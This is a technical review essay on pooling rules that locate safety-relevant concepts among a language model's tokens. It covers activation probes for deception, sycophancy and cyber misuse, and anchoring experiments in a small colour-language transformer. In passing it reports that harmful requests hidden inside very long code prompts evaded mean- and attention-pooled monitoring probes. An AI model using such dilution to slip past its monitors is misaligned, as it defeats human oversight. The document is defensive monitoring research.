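In brain scans, even the ranking of slices by attention weight may depend little on their content. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) used scans with a label on every slice and found that attention did no better than a baseline that favours slices near the middle, where bleeding often shows. A test on text would need a similar control, such as always choosing the last token.

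### Finding the faulty step in a solution

Reasoning chains are the closest case in language models. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a model trained with max pooling relied only on the last step. The paper argues that attention pooling could likewise put all its weight on the last step, but this remains a prediction.

The paper objects more broadly that learned weights need not follow the standard assumption. It instead uses an exponential average, which computes each weight from the step's own error score, so a step that scores lower than the rest can't get most of the weight. This also hinders the shortcut in Raff and Holt's test. Suppose a negative bag holds five background vectors that score 1 and a marker that scores 0. Learned attention can give the marker all the weight and bring the bag's score down to 0. With the same scores, the exponential average at a sharpness of 1 gives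 the bag a score of 0.93.

Attention pooling was one of the learned rules that the exponential average beat in the paper's comparison. Even with the exponential average, the error is located from the steps' error probabilities rather than their weights. One of the paper's examples asks for the smallest sum of distinct whole numbers whose product is 84, and the solution goes wrong at the third of four steps by using 2 twice. The model gave the steps error probabilities of 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94. At a sharpness of 1, the fourth step would get 36% of the weight and the third 33%, so choosing the highest weight would select the wrong step. Choosing the first step with an error probability above one half correctly selects the third.

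The scores are still far from reliable. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with labels that marked only whether the final answer was right averaged an F1 of 40.2 over four sets of mathematics problems. Its F1 ranged from 65.7 on GSM8K, the easiest set, to 19.9 on Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH it recognised 84.6% of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 11.3% of the flawed ones.

On questions from 14 subjects, a smaller model had the opposite problem. It wrongly found errors in about two thirds of correct solutions, though it located the first error in 75.6% of flawed ones. A model trained with a label on every step did only slightly better. It wrongly found errors in 63.6% of correct solutions and located the first error in 77.1% of flawed ones, so coarse labels explain little of the failure in this case.

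A step is also much larger than a token. In the example about 84, a high score at the end of a step doesn't show whether the concept "error" sits at the second 2, at the end of the sentence or only in the summary.

### Repairs to attention pooling

One possible repair rewards the layer for spreading its weights. The usual measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ a_k ln a_k

For five tokens, the entropy H is 0 if one token has all the weight, 0.69 if two share it equally and 1.61 if all five do. A small reward for entropy would split the weight evenly between "repairs" and the full stop, because doing so doesn't increase the classification loss. But entropy doesn't depend on which two tokens share the weight. If the reward is too large, the weights spread to tokens that don't carry the concept, and if the concept has been copied to later tokens, the copies gain weight along with the original.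 A penalty on entropy would instead concentrate the weights, so they would miss more of the tokens that carry the concept.

*Additive MIL*, from 2022, changes the classifier instead. It scales each state by its attention weight, scores the scaled states separately and adds the scores, so each instance has an exact, signed contribution. The paper reports similar accuracy to ordinary models on pathology slides. In Hense and colleagues' digit tasks, an additive model's contributions were a better guide than its attention weights (0.79 against 0.54 on 4-Bags), but it classified bags less accurately. On Adjacent Pairs its AUROC was 0.77, against 0.88 for the ordinary design, because a sum of separate scores can't represent that a 3 matters only beside a 2 or a 4. This limitation should matter less in a transformer, whose states already combine information from earlier tokens. But that mixing also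 means a state's exact contribution doesn't necessarily come from its own token's content.

A loss on individual tokens can help even without token labels. Under the standard assumption, every token in a negative passage is a bystander, so training can push all their scores down. This should remove the shortcut in Raff and Holt's bags, because the background vectors also occur in negative bags and would have to score low. Only the true positives could then raise a positive bag's score. The method needs a model that scores tokens separately, and if annotators missed some lies, the model would learn to treat some carriers as bystanders.

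*CAR-MIL* (2026) proposes another extra training term, a counterfactual regulariser for attention. If the carriers are known in a few passages, a simpler term is −ln of the total weight on those carriers, which is zero only when they receive all the weight. These passages may be more useful for testing than for training, because high accuracy on passages is weak evidence that the weights are correct.

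### Attention weights in an anchoring loss

The obvious way to use the weights for anchoring is to average the tokens' distances d_k from the anchor:

A = Σ a_k d_k

Each weight is then the token's share of the pull. The anchor term must treat the weights as constants, so that only the classification task trains them. Otherwise, since the gradient with respect to e_k is a_k (d_k − A), training could lower the loss by moving weight to the tokens already closest to the anchor, without moving any states towards it. A learned sharpness has the same problem.

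Attention used this way could help most at the start of training. Mellowmax shares the pull according to each token's distance from the anchor. In an untrained network those distances are arbitrary, so mellowmax can lock on to the wrong token. A classifier's attention weights also draw on the difference between positive and negative passages. But a classifier that read the states of an untrained network would be useless at first, so the developer would have to take the weights from a finished model that reads the same text. Rathi and Radford's token filter is a precedent, since it used one model's labels to prepare data for another.

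The classifier's scores would probably be a better basis than its weights for sharing the pull among tokens. In the Dana example, sharing it according to the weights would give half to "May". Sharing it according to positive contributions would give 86% to "repairs", 14% to the full stop and none to "May". Using the scores alone would give "repairs" and the full stop equal shares.

The classifier's scores could also limit the damage from false positives. Attention weights add up to 1 in every passage, so a wrongly labelled passage would have as much influence as one that contains the concept. A developer could scale each passage's influence by its score, which would reduce the influence of passages that score low despite their label. This would help with random labelling mistakes but not systematic ones, because the classifier would learn those along with the concept.

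Neither the weights nor the scores can distinguish a carrier from a later copy, such as the record of red at the equals sign, because a classifier can use the carrier or the copy.

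## Where safety-relevant concepts sit among a model's tokens

Safety-relevant concepts can occupy anything from one token to a whole passage, so the standard assumption that one positive token makes a passage positive fits some of them much better than others. How sharply a pooling rule should concentrate the training signal depends on how many tokens carry the concept.

### Local, spread and relational concepts

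The name of a nerve agent is a local concept. A passage mentions sarin if the name occurs anywhere in it, so the standard assumption holds. If the tokeniser splits the name into pieces, the last piece is probably the best carrier. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites evidence that language models gather information about a long name at its final token. Max pooling or a sharp mellowmax suits a concept like this because it has only a few carriers, all strong.

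Tone is spread over a passage. A condescending reply may have no key token, only many that are slightly condescending, so an even average or a very soft rule works better. A sharp rule would anchor the concept to whichever token happened to be most condescending.

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes as well as what the speaker says. If Dana had not known about the crash, the same claim about the car would have been an honest mistake. Only states in which attention has combined the claim with the belief can carry the concept, and a fairly sharp rule would suit them. But the choice of rule probably matters less than the choice of training passages, which have to include the same words said honestly.

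*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) isolates this difficulty with a test set of 27 scenarios, each in an honest and a deceptive version. The user's question and the assistant's answer are identical in both versions, and only the background information before the conversation differs. A detector that used only the words of the answer would therefore do no better than chance, but one that uses the answer's token states can do better because those states also contain information from the background.

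That information could still reflect the wording of the prompt rather than an intention to deceive. In the same study's training data, an instruction describes the assistant as either honest or deceptive, and the assistant then begins to state a true fact. A probe could separate the two cases by detecting a record of the word "deceptive" in the later states.

A concept's name isn't enough to determine whether it is spread over a passage or depends on one word. Fulsome praise spreads over a reply, but sycophancy can also depend on a single word. In an example from Bajwa and Poesio's data, a user who claims to be a geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the sycophantic reply agrees. "Germany" is sycophantic there only because it is false and the user said it first. To keep a probe from simply detecting agreement, 29% of the negative examples are replies that agree with a user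 who is right.

Misuse of a model for hacking is also a mixed case. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that treats deploying a worm as always harmful, developing a patch as never harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only if the purpose is malicious. A label for "harmful hacking" therefore covers some passages where specific tokens indicate the harm and others where the harm depends on how a command relates to its purpose.

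### A small tail of strong tokens

When annotators label a whole sentence or image region with a concept, only a few of its tokens may express that concept strongly. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored every token by the dot product of its state with a concept vector. They used CLIP for images, Qwen3-Embedding-4B for text and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct for both. Their concept vectors included averages of example states, the weights of linear classifiers, vectors built from clusters, and sparse-autoencoder features.

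Most tokens inside the labelled regions did not stand out. On OpenSurfaces, a set of images with labelled surfaces, even in the best layers, only about 40% of them were above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that percentile. Goldberg and colleagues call these extreme tokens SuperActivators and predict that a concept is present if a sample contains at least one, which amounts to max pooling with a threshold.

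The table gives F1 scores for detection with linear-classifier vectors in Llama. The first three datasets contain images, and the others contain text, including essays with labelled parts of an argument (PERSUADE) and passages with labelled emotions (GoEmotions). "Summary state" is a single state that represents the whole sample, and "asking" means putting the question to the model in words.

| Data | Last token | Mean | Summary state | Asking | Highest token |
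|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The highest-scoring token gives the best results on every dataset. It outperforms the best alternative by 0.14 on COCO, its largest margin, and by 0.09 to 0.12 on text.

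A maximum could work well even if most tokens in a region had high scores, so the team also varied the threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5 to 10% of token scores from the labelled regions exceeded it. These are percentages of the region, so if a label covers 200 tokens in a passage of 1,000, about 10 to 20 tokens will exceed the threshold on average, or 1 to 2% of the passage. Sparse-autoencoder features, however, gave similar results across thresholds, perhaps because their training already favours sparse activity.

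The other 90% of the region may still carry some information about the concept. Under a max rule, one bystander above the threshold is enough for a false alarm. If each negative passage has 1,000 bystanders and the threshold is at their 98th percentile, about 20 will exceed it in each passage. The best threshold therefore has to be very high, which excludes weaker tokens even if they could contribute to an average or a sum. The experiment identifies the tokens that are safe to use one at a time, and may miss other carriers.

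Goldberg and colleagues used the strongest tokens to find the rest of the region. They averaged the states of the SuperActivators in a sample, then used nine attribution methods to find the parts of the input that aligned the model's states with that average. For all nine methods, the resulting maps for Llama on COCO and PERSUADE matched the human labels at least as well as maps based on the general concept vector. An anchoring procedure could similarly start from strong tokens to find weaker carriers in the same passage.

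### How attention could produce the tail

The proposed explanation is an attention head that responds to a concept and writes the same concept back. If s_i is token i's score for the concept, the head changes it to

s_i′ = s_i + λ Σ_j α_ij s_j

The weights α_ij add up to 1 over j and are proportional to exp(γ s_i s_j). The constants γ and λ set how strongly the head reads and writes the concept. A token with a high score attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens, so it gains more of the concept, while a token with a score of zero attends to all tokens equally and gains their plain average.

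Suppose ten tokens have scores of 1, 0.5 and eight zeros, with λ = 1 and γ = 2. After one step, the top two scores are 1.48 and 0.79, and the other eight are each 0.15. The gap between the top two tokens has grown from 0.5 to 0.70, but the gap between the second token and the rest has grown from 0.5 to only 0.64. Over several layers, the highest scores move further from the rest. Eventually all the strong tokens attend to the same extreme token and receive nearly the same addition, which shrinks their relative differences. The tail therefore exists only for a limited number of layers.

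The same step gives every bystander a small amount of the concept (0.15 in the example). Attention can thus single out the carriers while leaving a trace of the concept on the other tokens.

The upper gaps grow faster only if the scores, weighted by attention, are already skewed towards high values. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain this initial skew. The theory also requires an attention head that reads and writes along the same direction, and the rest of the layer must be weak enough to count as noise. For every concept in every model, the team found heads with positive alignment for both reading and writing. This is a lenient test, because a quarter of heads would pass if the signs were random, and a large model has hundreds of heads. The team found better evidence by disabling these heads, which narrowed the gap between the tail and the other tokens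 more than disabling random heads did.

The proof that every gap widens also doesn't apply directly to language models like Llama. The equation lets every token attend to every other, but in Llama a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so an early token and a late one use different sets of scores.

### Signals that survive averaging

In Anthropic work, Der and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach and trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's average state over each turn. They reasoned that averaging mostly cancels out details specific to one word or position but preserves topic, style and persona, which recur across the turn. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and about 1.58 million turns from real chats. Each turn got about 128 active features, regardless of its length.

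In one turn, an assistant says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, but the right answer is 88. The averaged features included one for incorrect answers to puzzles of this type. An ordinary autoencoder, applied token by token, produced features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the error.

To test this more widely, the team had one language model summarise each turn under 24 headings and another judge which list of features described the turn more completely. The averaged features won 87.9% of comparisons with four alternatives, but they were worse at telling turns apart. When the judge had to match a list of features to the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with averaged features and 95.0% with the features that were strongest at any single token.

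The reconstruction errors also show how much detail averaging loses. On a scale where an output of zero has an error of 1, the averaged autoencoder had an error of 0.097 on averages and 1.799 on single tokens. A nested design trained on both had errors of 0.116 and 0.167, so one dictionary can hold both kinds of information. However, the nested features won only 31.5% of the completeness comparisons.

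Averaging worked even on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the average length in training. For a financial document of nearly 27,000 tokens, the averaged features included macroeconomics, which was absent from the token-by-token features. But a topic like that runs through the whole document, whereas a dangerous request of 30 tokens would make up only 0.1% of the average.

This is good evidence that averages preserve broad properties, though the completeness test favours averages because a summary under general headings leaves out most details of wording. It is weaker evidence that the properties are spread evenly over the tokens. A score of 10 at one token and 0 at nineteen others gives the same average as 0.5 at all twenty, so the error about 95 could be mainly at the last few tokens.

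For anchoring in language models, Fraser and Wielopolski suggest a weak pull on every token. This averages the tokens' distances from the anchor, so each state moves according to its own angle. A loss on the average state would instead add the same small vector to every token's gradient. That seems the more natural choice for tone, since the whole passage could shift while the tokens kept their differences.

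### Safety probes trained on passage labels

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared pooling rules more directly in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes for safety monitoring to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote the training passages, and each passage had one label. The probes used the token states at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and they were tested on six other sets of text.

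Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best and differed little. Using only the last token consistently did badly. Max pooling came close to the best methods on only one medical dataset, where particular words may have been enough to show that the stakes were high. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires every token of the conversation.

The highest-scoring token worked well in Goldberg and colleagues' tests, which doesn't contradict this. Their labels covered objects, emotions and parts of an argument, which usually fill only part of a sample, while high stakes are a property of a situation. They also scored the tokens with a concept vector they already had. A probe trained through max pooling learns its direction from one token per passage at a time, and may learn a worse direction as a result.

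McKenzie and colleagues' hand-written tests show what their attention probe relied on. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and deleting "emergency" reversed the result. Putting a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary before a request for instructions on harassing people lowered the second request's score, which looks like dilution. In another prompt, the token "jammer" had the highest score for the concept, but most of the attention weight fell on "research" and "purposes", and the probe failed to detect the danger. The scores again identified the token carrying the concept better than the weights did.

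Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling in probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy on a smaller Llama model. The best pooling rule depended on the behaviour and the data. The researchers also chose by hand which tokens the probes used, which is information a passage label doesn't provide. In one deception example, they used 7 of 56 tokens, all in the assistant's answer. For high stakes, they removed the tokens that format a chat, which made up 53% of a training passage and diluted the signal. Anyone who pools over a conversation can also remove formatting tokens, since these are known not to express the concept.

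The final token alone is usually too narrow a choice for a truth probe. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* compares its multiple-instance probe, trained on all the tokens of a statement, with a similar probe trained only on the last token. The multiple-instance probe did better except with two chat models on word definitions, where the probes performed about equally. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) later adopted the multiple-instance probe as its main probe.

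Average pooling and softmax pooling can also both fail on the same data. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) describes probes trained on about 250,000 short stories. Average pooling performed poorly, probably because it included too many uninformative tokens, and softmax pooling often put most of its weight on a single token.

### What happens when the passage gets longer

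In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. They then hid harmful requests in large amounts of ordinary code, at the start, at the end or just before the last block. Harmless long prompts, built in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

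| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Max | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Max, on a probe trained with attention | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within short windows, then max | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

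Mean and attention pooling seem to work on short prompts but miss the concept in nearly all long ones. Max pooling raises more false alarms as prompts get longer, because each extra token is another chance for one. False alarms were a much worse problem when the team trained a probe with attention pooling and switched to max pooling afterwards. Attention can give almost no weight to an irrelevant token with a high score, so training does little to lower that score, and max pooling then picks it up.

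The window rule is a good compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute an attack and a single stray token has less influence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best probe smoothed the scores and gave more weight in the loss to tokens with high scores.

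Training on long prompts also solved the problem for attention, but it took 22 times the resources. Each figure in the table comes from the best of 100 training runs, chosen on separate validation data, so a single run could do worse.

The long attacks resemble a local concept, since a short request makes an otherwise harmless prompt positive. High stakes are more like a spread concept. The best rule from one of these studies could therefore give poor results on the other's task, even though both studies train on passage labels and aim to detect harm.

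### Labels on shorter stretches

A probe can catch a long attack without being able to locate it. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI measured the two abilities separately. Their training data contained 52,387 conversations, many of them with AI agents that use tools, and the median length was 18,600 tokens. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and labeled each chunk as harmful or not. The team then trained pairs of probes that differed only in their labels. One probe in each pair learned from the chunk labels, and the other learned from a single label on the whole conversation.

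The table gives the range over three learning rates. The measure is an AUROC restricted to false-positive rates of at most 10% and rescaled so that random guessing scores 0.5.

| Training labels | Locating harmful requests | Locating harmful assistance | Detecting harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| On chunks | 0.889–0.900 | 0.843–0.863 | 0.939–0.947 |
| On whole conversations | 0.596–0.654 | 0.614–0.624 | 0.950–0.960 |

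Whole-conversation labels were slightly better for detecting the concept but far worse for locating it. This is the most direct evidence that a detector can be good at identifying passages that contain a safety-relevant concept but poor at locating the tokens that carry it.

Part of the gap may come from the probe's recurrent design. Once the probe has detected harm, a label on the whole conversation never penalises it for giving high scores to everything that follows. Chunk labels do, and with them the recurrent probe located harm better than one that scored each token separately (0.884 against 0.835). Jang and Kwon used only labels on whole bags, and found that adding a recurrent network to the scores made location worse. Context in the scores can therefore improve or worsen location, depending on how local the labels are.

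The pooling may also have been too soft. The comparison used a softmax with a sharpness of 2 over all the tokens in a conversation. In a conversation of 18,600 tokens, a single token carrying the concept would need a raw score 4.9 points above all the others to get half the weight. The team varied the learning rate but not the sharpness in this comparison, so sharper pooling might have located harm better.

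Chunk labels did not remove the influence of the surrounding text either. At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations, the final probe flagged 0.8% of chunks in harmless conversations but 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful conversations. The researchers read some of the latter chunks and many seemed harmful, so wrong labels explain part of the difference.

### Reading a concept is easier than placing one

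All these methods read concepts from already trained models. A probe that relies on the wrong token may raise a false alarm, but it doesn't change the model. An anchor term that acts on the wrong token changes what that token represents, and later layers adapt to the change. A pooling rule that works for a probe may therefore fail when the same signal trains the network.

How well a direction detects a concept can also differ from how well it controls the model, as it did for Ying and colleagues' truth directions. Bajwa and Poesio tested their directions for both. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression gave the better detector, but the difference between the two class averages had more effect on the model. The reverse was true for sycophancy.

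Fraser and Wielopolski want to anchor concepts early in training, which poses another problem. Goldberg and colleagues found that, in a trained network, the scores of tokens inside and outside a labelled region overlapped heavily in the early layers and separated only in deeper ones. The attention heads that produce this separation may not exist yet early in training. Without them, a sharp pooling rule would have no distinct tail of high-scoring tokens to select and could select the wrong token.

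## Anchoring in a transformer with labels on whole sequences

In 2026, Fraser applied anchoring, with both pull and repulsion, to a small transformer trained with labels on whole lines of text. This directly tested whether training can identify which token a label refers to. His progress report on Manifund describes six of these experiments, numbered 2.1.6 to 2.1.11. Before running each one, he committed its method, hypotheses and pass criteria to Git, a version-control system. Several hypotheses failed, and he used those failures to design later experiments.

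### The colour language and its labels

Fraser first had to find a language that the model could learn. When he spelled colours letter by letter and added hexadecimal codes, the model couldn't name the answer to equations it hadn't seen in training. He then gave each colour its own token and tried vocabularies of 27, 64, 216 and 4,096 colours. With 216 colours (six levels each of red, green and blue), the model solved new equations almost perfectly. The model has four layers and follows nGPT, a transformer design that keeps every state at length 1.

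The model receives colours only as arbitrary tokens in equations. Yet a linear probe fitted to the initial vectors of 215 colours could roughly predict the red, green and blue values of the one left out. Without anchoring, no colour lay along any particular axis, and the states were nearly at right angles to all 64 axes, so reserving axis 1 for red should leave plenty of room for everything else.

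In the first four experiments, the label depends on the first operand, the colour before the plus sign. A line that starts with pure red gets the label "red" 8% of the time, and lines that start with nearby colours sometimes get it too. About 0.12% of all lines get a label. Pure red accounts for 31% of those, and the ten reddest colours for 85%. The labelling formula from the autoencoder experiments gives all three figures when applied to the first operand, so it can also give the probability of a label for each colour.

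| First operand | Chance of a label | Share of labelled lines |
|---|---|---|
| Pure red (#f00) | 8% | 31% |
| Slightly orange red (#f30) | 3.4% | 13% |
| Darker red (#c00) | 1.3% | 5% |
| Orange (#f60) | 1.3% | 5% |
| Yellow (#ff0) | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Cyan (#0ff) | 0 | 0 |

These labels have all three defects of passage labels. They don't identify the token, they are missing from 92% of the lines that start with pure red, and most of them fall on lines that start with another colour. "Blue + red" never gets a label in the first four experiments, although it contains red.

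### An even pull moves everything

Experiment 2.1.6 averaged the anchor term over all the states in labelled lines, so the term pulled on the plus sign as strongly as on "red". Fraser deliberately left out repulsion. When he measured how closely the states aligned with axis 1, red was where he intended, but the other colours had also moved towards the anchor.

A labelled line can have any colour as its second operand, so an even pull also acts on blue and green, which explains the drift. Each of these colours is the second operand in only about one labelled line in 216, but nothing but the colour-mixing task opposes the pull. The network may also have learned a shortcut, since adding the same vector to every state brings all five tokens closer to the anchor at once.

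Experiment 2.1.7 tested two remedies for the drift, separately and together. One restored repulsion from axis 1. The other applied the pull only to the first operand, which amounts to a token label and would be unrealistic for a language model. Both reduced the drift, the second more than the first, and combining them reduced it somewhat further. So repulsion can partly make up for not knowing the token.

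The even pull also affected the other positions in a line. When the first operand was red, the states at all these positions pointed towards the anchor. Repulsion is poorly suited to correcting this in the later layers, because the states there can hold a record of red that never occurs in lines without red.

In experiment 2.1.8, Fraser varied the strength of the repulsion and how long it stayed high, to stop the general drift without shrinking the margin between red and the other colours. Keeping repulsion high for longer did both, which no earlier setting had done. It remained unclear whether the colours between red and non-red were well graded.

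### Letting the pull choose its token

Experiment 2.1.9 replaced the even average with mellowmax pooling over the positions in each line. At the embedding (the initial vectors, before any layer has acted), the pull settled on the first operand, although nothing had specified that position. Grading improved, and the colours unlike red were about as unaligned as in a network with no anchor.

This result depends on the unlabelled lines. Counts of labelled lines alone would not predict it, because the plus sign occurs in every labelled line and pure red is the first operand in fewer than a third. Repulsion acts on the plus sign in more than 800 lines for every line that pulls it. Pure red occurs as an operand about 25 times for every time it occurs in a line labelled because of it. The bystanders easily meet Doran and Ray's condition, because they nearly always occur in lines without red.

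Fraser tried several levels of sharpness, and only the softest kept the colours graded in every run. This fits the argument that a sharp rule can lock on to the wrong token early in training, but doesn't confirm it, because losing the grading is a different failure from anchoring the wrong token.

A sharp rule could spoil the grading even if it always chose the right token. Suppose a labelled line starts with an orange whose distance from the anchor is 0.5, and its other four tokens are at right angles to the anchor. At a sharpness of 1, the orange gets 29% of the line's pull, while a fully aligned red in its place would get 40%. At a sharpness of 10, the orange gets 97% and the red more than 99%. Colours that are already well aligned therefore get a larger share of the pull under the soft rule, while any labelled near-red gets almost the same share as red under the sharp rule.

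The right shape for the grading is still an open question. Fraser scored it against a target similar to the suppression results in autoencoders, but the measured alignment looked more like a sigmoid, which stays low, rises steeply and then levels off. The shape would matter for removal because it would affect how much suppression damages colours close to red. If damage follows the square of the cosine, as it did in the autoencoders, suppression would damage a colour with a cosine of 0.9 81% as much as red, and one with a cosine of 0.5 25% as much. With a steep curve, few colours would have intermediate cosines, so suppression would damage some near-reds almost as much as red and barely affect colours slightly further away.

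Up to this point the label had always come from the first operand, so the pull could have succeeded by favouring the first position. Experiment 2.1.10 removed that possibility by letting either operand trigger the label, so a fixed preference for one position would be wrong about half the time. The pull went to the operand whose colour had triggered the label. The method was as selective as a version in which Fraser specified the correct position.

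This is good evidence that a line label can be enough to find a carrier, at least when the carrier is a recognisable token. It is less clear what should happen in the later layers. Fraser notes that a position other than the operand might have been a better choice there, since attention in earlier layers could already have moved the colour elsewhere.

### Which settings the method needs

Fraser had inherited many of the settings from earlier experiments, some from the autoencoders, and didn't know which ones mattered. Experiment 2.1.11 first replaced the changing weights with constants and shortened the training. It then searched over the strength of the anchor term, the sharpness of the pooling and the total amount of repulsion. The anchor term worked just as well at a constant strength, and half as much training was enough. But repulsion had to change over time, because constant repulsion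 with the same total lost the grading.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a colour gets a label in a share p of its lines, the anchor term has strength a, the repulsion has strength b, and c is the colour's cosine with the anchor. Ignoring the task and the other tokens, the average penalty for that colour is

p a (1 − c) + b c²

which is lowest at c = pa/(2b), or at 1 if that is larger. A constant repulsion would therefore make each colour's alignment proportional to how often it gets a label. If the strengths were such that pure red just reached the anchor, #f30 would settle at 0.43 and #f60 at 0.17, because the chance of a label falls so steeply. When repulsion fades, the network's own sense of which colours are similar has more influence. The calculation leaves out too much to be a full explanation, but it shows that constant repulsion can turn an accident of the labelling into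 the geometry of the concept.

### What the accuracy figures leave open

All the anchored networks in the main comparisons had an accuracy within 0.02 of the unanchored network's, counting only exactly correct answers. Fraser also increased the strength of the method until accuracy fell, and his main experiments used strengths well below that point. Linear probes recovered the colour cube roughly as well as before, though he describes that comparison as noisy.

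This is reassuring about the model as a whole but not about red. If the operands are equally likely to be any of the 216 colours, only 0.9% of lines have pure red in either position. A network could get all of those lines wrong and still lose less than 0.01 in overall accuracy. Accuracy on red equations alone would better test whether anchoring damages the concept it moves.

In other respects the evidence is more convincing than it was for the autoencoders, where the main results came from the best of 60 networks. For the transformer, Fraser averaged the alignment over several random seeds and had committed to his hypotheses in advance. But the results still concern one concept in one very small model.

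### From five tokens to a paragraph

The soft pooling that worked in these experiments may fail in longer text. A low sharpness that favours the carrier among five tokens would pull almost evenly on 1,000, and an even pull dragged every colour to the anchor. Raising the sharpness would restore the carrier's share, but Fraser's sharper settings lost the grading in some runs. Experiments on five-token lines can't show whether any setting avoids both problems in a 1,000-token passage.

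Red also has its own token, so its representation exists before the first layer, whereas a lie has no token of its own. In the paragraph about Dana's car, the initial vector for "repairs" is the same as in any honest paragraph, so anchoring the early layers on passages like this one would shift the vectors of words that merely tend to occur near lies.

Fraser wrote that a language with one token per concept isn't a good test of a transformer. He had trained models on a harder version in which each colour has a random four-letter name, with lines such as "v s q v + t e f q = m n i h". The models learned it well, and a probe could read the colour of the answer at the final layer. The six anchoring experiments used the simpler language, so the harder version would be a natural next test. The pull would then have to select a state that combines information from all four letters.

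The colour language also lacks the two kinds of label error that should cause the most trouble. Wrong labels fall mostly on near-reds rather than unrelated colours, as in the autoencoder experiments. Any colour can appear beside any other, so none regularly appears with red the way "detective" appeared with lies in the police interviews. The answer to the equation does depend on red, but it is a mixture that arguably should be partly aligned.

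Another difficulty with anchoring one direction across the whole residual stream is that concepts in ordinary language models don't stay in one direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* followed 17 concepts through 29 models and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where the model assembles it. In 15.4% of the 493 cases, the two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.1. A single anchor would force such a concept into one direction at layers where the model would otherwise use different ones.

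Individual neurons provide contrary evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The two findings are compatible, because each neuron could write in a stable direction while different neurons contribute to the concept at different depths, making their sum rotate. A fixed anchor would then be less unnatural than the rotation suggests. The colour model can't show whether this happens, because red is already complete at the embedding.

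### A large language model trained on chunk labels

The nearest counterpart in natural language is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues trained it to use labelled concepts in its predictions (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026). It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens. An automatic annotator divided the training text into chunks, normally around 150 tokens for web pages and 256 for code and mathematics, and labelled each chunk with concepts from a list of more than 33,000.

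Just before the model predicts a token, a concept module rebuilds its state h as

h̄ = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of directions for the labelled concepts, each weighted by how strongly the module detects that concept in the token. The second part, u, does the same for concepts the model discovers without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The model learns the direction for each labelled concept during training, whereas in anchoring the direction is chosen in advance. But the directions are stored in the model's weights, where a developer can look them up.

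The team used noisy-OR over the hidden tokens of a chunk to connect token scores with the chunk's label. Many weak token scores can add up to a high chunk score, as they can in the speech recognisers trained with this rule, so the model can have a low loss on chunk labels without locating the concept.

Chunk labels were not enough for Madsen and colleagues to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its states. The loss had to specify which tokens should respond, so they added a data set of about 400 million tokens with concepts marked token by token. That is about 0.03% of the text in the model's first two stages of training. In a comparison of two shorter runs, adding this stage raised the combined score for expressing the concept and writing well from 1.088 to 1.189 and barely changed performance on other tasks.

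The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token labels, because the same stage introduced two new loss terms. One rewarded the module for detecting the added concept, and the other rewarded the model for producing words typical of it. The team also didn't test whether a soft minimum could have found the tokens from chunk labels. Still, their work is a practical precedent for combining cheap labels on nearly all the text with token labels on a small sample. Fraser's restriction to the first operand, the more effective of his two remedies for the drift, also supports this approach.

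### Suppression and the planned steps

Fraser has shown that he can anchor the concept of red in a transformer, but not that he can remove it. When he reported the six experiments, he had not yet tested any intervention on the anchored concept. That report was still the latest update on his Manifund profile on 2 December 2026.

He expects suppression to make the model's answers nearly random on equations that involve red and to leave its other answers intact. The model would still receive the other operand, so it might do somewhat better than a random guess among 216 colours. A fair baseline would be a model given the second colour but not the first.

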